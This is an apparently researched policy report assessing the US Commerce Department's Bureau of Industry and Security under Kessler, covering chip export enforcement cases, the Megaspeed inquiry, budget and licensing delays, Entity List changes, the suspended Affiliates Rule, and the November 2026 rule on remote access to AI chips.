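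The largest case is *United States v. Liaw*, which federal prosecutors brought in New York in March 2026. They accuse three people of conspiring to send China $2.5 billion of servers containing advanced chips through front companies in Southeast Asia. The American company Super Micro made the servers, and one defendant, Yih-Shyan Liaw, was a co-founder, executive and board member of the company. Each defendant faces up to 20 years in prison if convicted. The alleged scheme was worth slightly more than Nvidia's licensed chip sales to China in the quarter to October 2026. Kessler had told his staff to put this kind of case first. BIS agents helped lead the investigation, so the bureau deserves part of the credit, although the Justice Department made the decision to prosecute.

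Another investigation has raised questions about Kessler's own conduct. In 2024, BIS began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, for possible export violations. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of sales to the company, and in June its agents inspected Megaspeed's premises with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month. The Justice Department later took over the case and had announced no charges as of the joint statement in November 2026.

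The joint statement does not explain why the case moved. Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026) quotes at length a New York Times account based on current and former officials and others familiar with the matter. According to that account, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed the investigators for information about the inquiry and said that Kessler had given the company permission to contact them. Some officials thought Kessler's dealings with Nvidia broke government procedure and might taint the case, and the government moved it to avoid that risk.

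Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book". According to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), Kessler reportedly used the same phrase when he told his staff how to handle the case, hours after they forwarded the emails. The staff had declined to meet Nvidia. If these accounts are right, Kessler may have made the inquiry harder for his bureau to finish, though he did not order anyone to drop it. It is still unclear what he and Nvidia discussed.

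### What became of the TSMC investigation

BIS does not appear to have announced any outcome in the TSMC case, which prompted Kessler's strongest words at his hearing. Less than six weeks after the hearing, Reuters reported that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more over the Sophgo chip found in Huawei's processor. The maximum fine is twice the value of the transactions, so a $1 billion fine would imply sales of at least $500 million.

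BIS usually opens such a case with a proposed charging letter, which lists the violations and the possible fine and gives the company 30 days to respond. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* reported that the government had not yet taken official action against TSMC. Cao (2025), in *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation*, wrote that it was unclear how or when the matter would end.

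TSMC is not among the companies that BIS penalised in fiscal 2025, and Kessler did not mention it among the landmark cases he described in July 2026. BIS called Applied Materials' $252 million penalty its second-largest "stand-alone" penalty ever, behind Seagate's, so it cannot have imposed a billion-dollar penalty of that kind on TSMC before February 2026. The investigation may still be open, or BIS may have closed it without a fine. BIS sent 455 warning letters in fiscal 2025 and did not name the recipients in its annual report.

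There could be good reasons for leniency toward TSMC, which reported the discovery to the US government itself and which Sophgo may have deceived. But neither point seems to rule out a penalty. BIS fined Exyte for "causing" transfers to SMIC that unaffiliated distributors had carried out, even though Exyte had disclosed the transfers and cooperated, according to Arnold & Porter (2026). Without an explanation from BIS, it is hard to tell whether the bureau judged TSMC less culpable or has not finished the case.

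### Does BIS have enough people?

Kessler says BIS does not have enough enforcement staff. He told the House committee in July 2026 that his enforcement officials were "overburdened, with more cases and leads than they can handle", and that the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". In his written answers to Warren, he had promised only to review whether BIS had enough staff. He has since asked Congress twice for a large increase.

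The administration requested $303 million for BIS for the 2026 fiscal year. Axios reported that the money would pay for nearly 200 enforcement agents in the United States and raise the number of export control officers abroad from 12 to 30. Congress approved a 23% increase in the bureau's budget, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. Miller & Chevalier put the increase at $44 million, and the two figures together imply a budget of about $235 million. The enforcement unit's funding rose 40%, from $87 million to $122 million, but the administration had asked for a 123% increase.

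The request for 2027 is larger still:

| Enforcement unit | 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | $122 million | $301 million |
| Positions | 299 | 669 |
| Officials abroad | 25 | 65 |

It is unclear how much of this Congress has granted. The officials abroad are especially important for detecting diversion, because they visit foreign buyers to check whether goods are where the exporter said they would be. BIS completed 1,840 such checks in fiscal 2025, and its officers at embassies and consulates did about 88% of them. With only 12 officers, that would be roughly 135 checks each.

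Funding is only part of BIS's problem. GAO, the agency that audits the government for Congress, found that the bureau's funding roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024 and its funded positions grew from 403 to 585, but that it had no long-term plan for the workforce it needed.

There is no clear figure for how many people BIS has lost. In a 29 July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Warren wrote that about 20% of staff had left the Commerce Department as a whole, and she asked Kessler how many had left BIS. The bureau began hiring more agents and overseas officers after Congress increased its 2026 budget, so enforcement may have grown while other parts of BIS shrank.

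### Licensing delays

Warren also accused BIS of letting export licence applications pile up. In her letter she compared the average processing time of 62 days in 2025 with 38 days in 2023. Both figures match BIS's own, but BIS also reported an average of 60 days for 2024, so nearly all of the increase came before Kessler took over. He did not bring the average back down, though BIS points out that it dealt with a 43-day government shutdown and that 62 days is well within the 90-day legal benchmark.

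The average may leave out the worst delays, because BIS calculated it from the roughly 30,500 applications it processed in 2025, and an application held indefinitely would not count until the bureau decides it. Warren cited reports of such cases and calculated that BIS had processed 20% fewer applications than its yearly average for 2019 to 2023. *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that exporters reported far longer waits than BIS's 2023 average, though its sample leaned towards semiconductor companies.

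Warren, citing Politico, wrote that Kessler might be causing some of the delays himself by holding applications while he reviewed large numbers of documents. BIS handles about 120 applications every working day, so he could read only a small fraction, but his reviews could still hold up the most sensitive cases. The other departments that review applications can also add delays. The Information, by contrast, reported that he pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

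Warren asked Kessler whether he was personally reviewing applications and requested an answer by 12 August 2026. BIS does not appear to have published a reply. Two weeks before her letter, Kessler had offered a general defence, telling the House committee that licences were "being rubber-stamped" before Trump returned to office. Closer scrutiny could justify slower decisions on sensitive technology, but it is a weaker excuse for delaying routine exports, given his promise to the Senate not to burden American companies unduly.

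## Did BIS tighten its rules on Chinese companies, AI chips and chipmaking equipment?

BIS tightened its rules on Chinese companies during Kessler's first seven months, then suspended the most far-reaching change as part of a trade truce with Beijing. In 2026 it closed several gaps in the rules on AI chips, although it said other parts of the government had written the main rule. It changed its rules on chipmaking equipment much less.

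### Additions to the Entity List

Kessler had promised Warren he would consider listing more front companies, especially ones related to companies already on the Entity List. In March 2025, less than two weeks after the Senate confirmed him, BIS added about 80 organisations to the list, more than 50 of them Chinese, including several subsidiaries of Inspur, a Chinese server maker listed since 2023. His predecessors had probably done most of the preparation. In September BIS listed another 23 Chinese organisations and accused two of them of acquiring American chipmaking equipment for SMIC. In October it listed companies that it said had helped supply American parts for drones used by Iran-backed armed groups.

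After that, BIS seems to have stopped adding companies to its list for about a year. The government reportedly decided not to list DeepSeek and more than 100 other firms. Chinese companies already needed a licence for advanced AI chips, but a listing usually extends the licence requirement to everything BIS regulates, including ordinary electronics.

The next additions came on 23 November 2026, when BIS listed Megaspeed, the Singapore data-centre company it had begun investigating in 2024, and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. BIS will presume denial for any licence application to supply them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. BIS agents had inspected its premises 17 months before the listing.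 Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed at that time, so the listing mainly affects other suppliers.

Treasury Secretary Bessent publicly blamed the Commerce Department for the delay, saying it controlled the process, according to International Business Times' *Bessent Calls Out Commerce Over Megaspeed Scandal* (2026). His criticism is only partly fair. Commerce chairs the committee that decides on listings, and its agents had the inspection evidence, but the other departments could have outvoted it.

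### The Affiliates Rule and its suspension

Before September 2025, listing a company did not normally restrict its legally separate subsidiaries. A listed company could buy through a new subsidiary until BIS noticed and listed that one too. Warren had asked Kessler whether he would look at covering subsidiaries automatically, and he had promised only a review. The Affiliates Rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025, automatically extended the restrictions to any company in which listed companies together held at least half the ownership, directly or indirectly.

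Suppose one listed company owns 30% of a chip distributor and another owns 20%. Neither controls the distributor, but their stakes add up to 50%, so under the rule the distributor needs the same licences as its owners. The rule also applies to indirect ownership. If a listed company owns 60% of a holding company that owns half of a factory, the rule covers the factory, even though the listed company's economic share of it is only 30% (60% × 50%). This is because the rule treats the holding company as restricted and counts its full 50% stake.

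The rule was in force for 42 days. China condemned it, and on 9 October announced broad new controls on rare earths. Trump met Xi in South Korea at the end of October, and BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended the rule from 10 November. China also promised general licences for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users and their suppliers. This effectively removed some controls China had maintained since 2023, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*.

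When the year ended, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) kept the Affiliates Rule on hold until 10 January 2027. On the day BIS was due to publish the extension, China's commerce ministry extended its own suspension of export controls on 16 American organisations, also by two months. The ministry said it was carrying out what the two governments had agreed in their latest trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The matching dates suggest that both governments now treat the Affiliates Rule as something to bargain with. If BIS does not extend the suspension again, the rule should return automatically.

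### Did BIS relax controls at Xi's behest?

The suspension is the hardest case to reconcile with Kessler's "No". BIS had a restriction in force, Beijing objected to it, and BIS suspended it after the two presidents met. BIS had done something similar a few months earlier with chip-design software. In May 2025 it told the leading suppliers they needed licences to sell to China, and in early July it withdrew the requirement while the two governments were carrying out a trade agreement.

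The administration says it got rare earths in return for the suspension, which would make it a bargain rather than a favour to Xi. But Beijing wanted the concession, and a senator who heard an unqualified "No" could reasonably have thought it ruled out such a trade. Kessler's best defence is that Trump made the deal, and there is no public record of what Kessler advised.

The pause in new listings is easier to reconcile with his answer, because declining to add a company does not loosen an existing control. It is harder to reconcile with his promise to consider more listings, though he could have considered them and decided against it. Trump has come closest to giving a reason. Asked about the Megaspeed dispute, he suggested that Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*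 (2026). Trump was speculating about a single company, and nothing public indicates that Xi asked Washington to spare it. Still, Trump's remark makes it more likely that the truce affected which companies BIS listed.

### The gaps that the AI Diffusion Rule left behind

Kessler had told Warren he wanted "more effective, less burdensome" ways to control the spread of AI chips. On 13 May 2025, two days before the AI Diffusion Rule was to take effect, BIS announced it would rescind the rule and tell its staff not to enforce it in the meantime. It promised a replacement "in the future", according to *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. BIS also warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere risked violating US export controls.

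An announcement cannot amend a regulation, however, and the text of the AI Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. The law firm Pillsbury pointed out that companies had to decide how much legal risk to take. In November 2025 Warren asked the head of GAO to determine whether the announcement was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress. BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

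But the AI Diffusion Rule had also changed older controls that almost nobody wanted to lose. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to its unit in another country. The AI Diffusion Rule replaced this with a worldwide licence requirement, which made a separate one for Chinese companies unnecessary. Once BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, an exporter could argue that nothing prevented it from supplying a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia, for example. The opposing view was that BIS had given up only what the AI Diffusion Rule had added, so the 2023 requirement still applied.

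BIS took the second view in guidance issued on 31 May 2026, more than a year after the announcement. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes the guidance as resolving an ambiguity that the rollback had created. If BIS was right, anyone who had supplied such a unit without a licence in the meantime had broken the law. But it would be awkward to punish a company for misreading rules that BIS had left unclear for so long.

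The other gap concerned contract chipmakers such as TSMC, which may not know where their chips will end up, as in the Sophgo case. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), under which a chipmaker must presume that any logic chip made with an advanced process is a controlled AI chip. It could overcome the presumption in three main ways:

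- BIS had approved or authorised the chip's designer.
- The chipmaker packaged the chip itself outside China and confirmed that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors. (Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion.)
- A packaging company approved by BIS confirmed the transistor count.

The presumption determines how a chip is classified, but whether the chip needs a licence also depends on its destination and recipient. The destination hardly mattered while the worldwide licence requirement was in force, but without that requirement, a chipmaker could argue that it needed no licence to deliver even a presumed AI chip to a Chinese designer's office in Singapore. The May guidance weakened that argument by stating that the licence requirement followed Chinese companies abroad. It did not stop a designer from using an intermediary that concealed its Chinese ownership, or from understating the number of transistors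 in its chip.

### The rule of November 2026

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, dealt with both gaps. It formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule and, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), restores the earlier licence requirements for a large group of countries, including China. It also gives chipmakers fewer ways to overcome the presumption when BIS has not approved or authorised the chip's designer and the designer is in a place to which AI chip exports require a licence.

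The biggest change restricts remote access to chips. A Chinese company that cannot import an Nvidia chip can rent one in another country and use it over the internet. Under the new rule, exporters need a licence if they know chips are going to a data centre that will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. If a data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator must get the licence. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face export restrictions.

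The rule also requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter export controls.

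This rule is less burdensome than the AI Diffusion Rule and better aimed at the renting of chips abroad, but its effectiveness is less certain. BIS will review applications for remote access case by case, without a presumption of denial, so the outcome depends on how it uses its discretion. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. But a company could use many of the same chips to train a language model, and BIS would have to find out from abroad which the company was doing. Data centres must also trace who ultimately owns their customers, which is difficult if a customer hides behind a front company.

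The rule also does not fully address Warren's question about Chinese companies remotely using computers in the United States. The new control applies to chip exports and to transfers within foreign countries, so it does not seem to cover a Chinese company that rents computing power in the United States.

John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, called the rule "an important step" in the committee's 2026 statement, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*. The House had already passed a bill by Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, to extend export controls to remote access.

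### Who wrote the rule, and why it came out in November

Kessler had promised to review the risk of remote access and consider further steps, but it is unclear how much credit he deserves for the rule. BIS said in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) An agency rarely disclaims a rule it issues, and the wording may reflect the dispute between Bessent and Lutnick. Shortly before the release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* cited two people familiar with the process who said the Commerce Department was finalising the rule. Both accounts could be true if officials elsewhere wrote the text and BIS prepared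 it for publication.

News organisations, including the Wall Street Journal, linked the rule to Nvidia's Jensen Huang. He had resigned as chief executive the week before, after scrutiny of his relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive who is not related to him. NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) reported that American intelligence officials suspected her of working for Chinese intelligence, but said NPR had not verified this. NPR also said it was not known whether she had influenced Jensen Huang's lobbying for looser controls on sales to China. Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang on 23 November, hours before BIS listed Megaspeed, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

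Megaspeed's business was providing Chinese companies with computing power from Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres. The rule restricts this practice and singles out five countries, including Singapore, where Megaspeed is based, and Malaysia, where it operates data centres. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal.

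Officials were already drafting a rule on remote access in August 2026, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access*. The scandal therefore did not prompt the rule, but it probably made the government finish it sooner. NPR noted that the administration had previously resisted further rules on foreign access to American AI technology, and by mid-November Commerce was under pressure to show that it took Megaspeed seriously. The rule came out on the day Trump left for a trip to Asia, where he expected to meet Xi, so the truce did not prevent every new restriction.

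### Chipmaking equipment

Kessler had promised to consider strengthening the controls on chipmaking equipment that he inherited. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) had extended American controls to some machines made in other countries, but exempted allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, which have major equipment makers.

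The clearest change under Kessler affected foreign-owned factories in China. Samsung and SK Hynix, South Korea's two big memory-chip makers, and TSMC had "validated end-user" status, which let their Chinese plants receive American equipment without a licence for each shipment. In August 2025 BIS announced it would end this status for the Korean companies' plants, and it soon did the same for TSMC's plant in Nanjing. Both changes took effect at the end of the year. BIS said it would license what the plants needed to keep running, but not equipment to expand or upgrade them. It then approved annual licences for 2026.

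This gave BIS more control over what enters the plants and let it reconsider every year. But it did not directly restrict any Chinese chipmaker, and it could help one of them, CXMT, which competes with Samsung and SK Hynix in memory chips.

Huawei, SMIC and CXMT were among the Chinese companies that Warren had named. BIS does not appear to have announced that it was revoking the remaining licences for Huawei and SMIC, or to have put CXMT on the Entity List. It can revoke a licence or impose a new requirement by private letter, so it may have acted without announcing it. BIS also does not seem to have published the result of the review of Huawei and SMIC that Kessler had promised. It did punish companies for supplying SMIC, most severely Applied Materials, but those cases enforced existing rules.

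Some senators want Congress to go further. One proposal would compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers. Kessler had told his staff that he meant to press allies for the controls Washington wanted, but the proposal's supporters apparently do not think he has secured enough.

### Warren's request for records

Kessler had promised more firmly to comply when committee leaders requested licensing records under ECRA. Warren made such a request in July 2026.

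Neither BIS nor Warren appears to have said publicly whether she received the records. ECRA treats most licensing information as confidential, so BIS may have answered her privately. But the records Mast released in November show that at least one congressional committee had received figures on chip licences. If BIS had still not given Warren the equivalent records by then, it could hardly cite the work of compiling them as the reason. Withholding them would break one of the few promises Kessler made without reserving any discretion.
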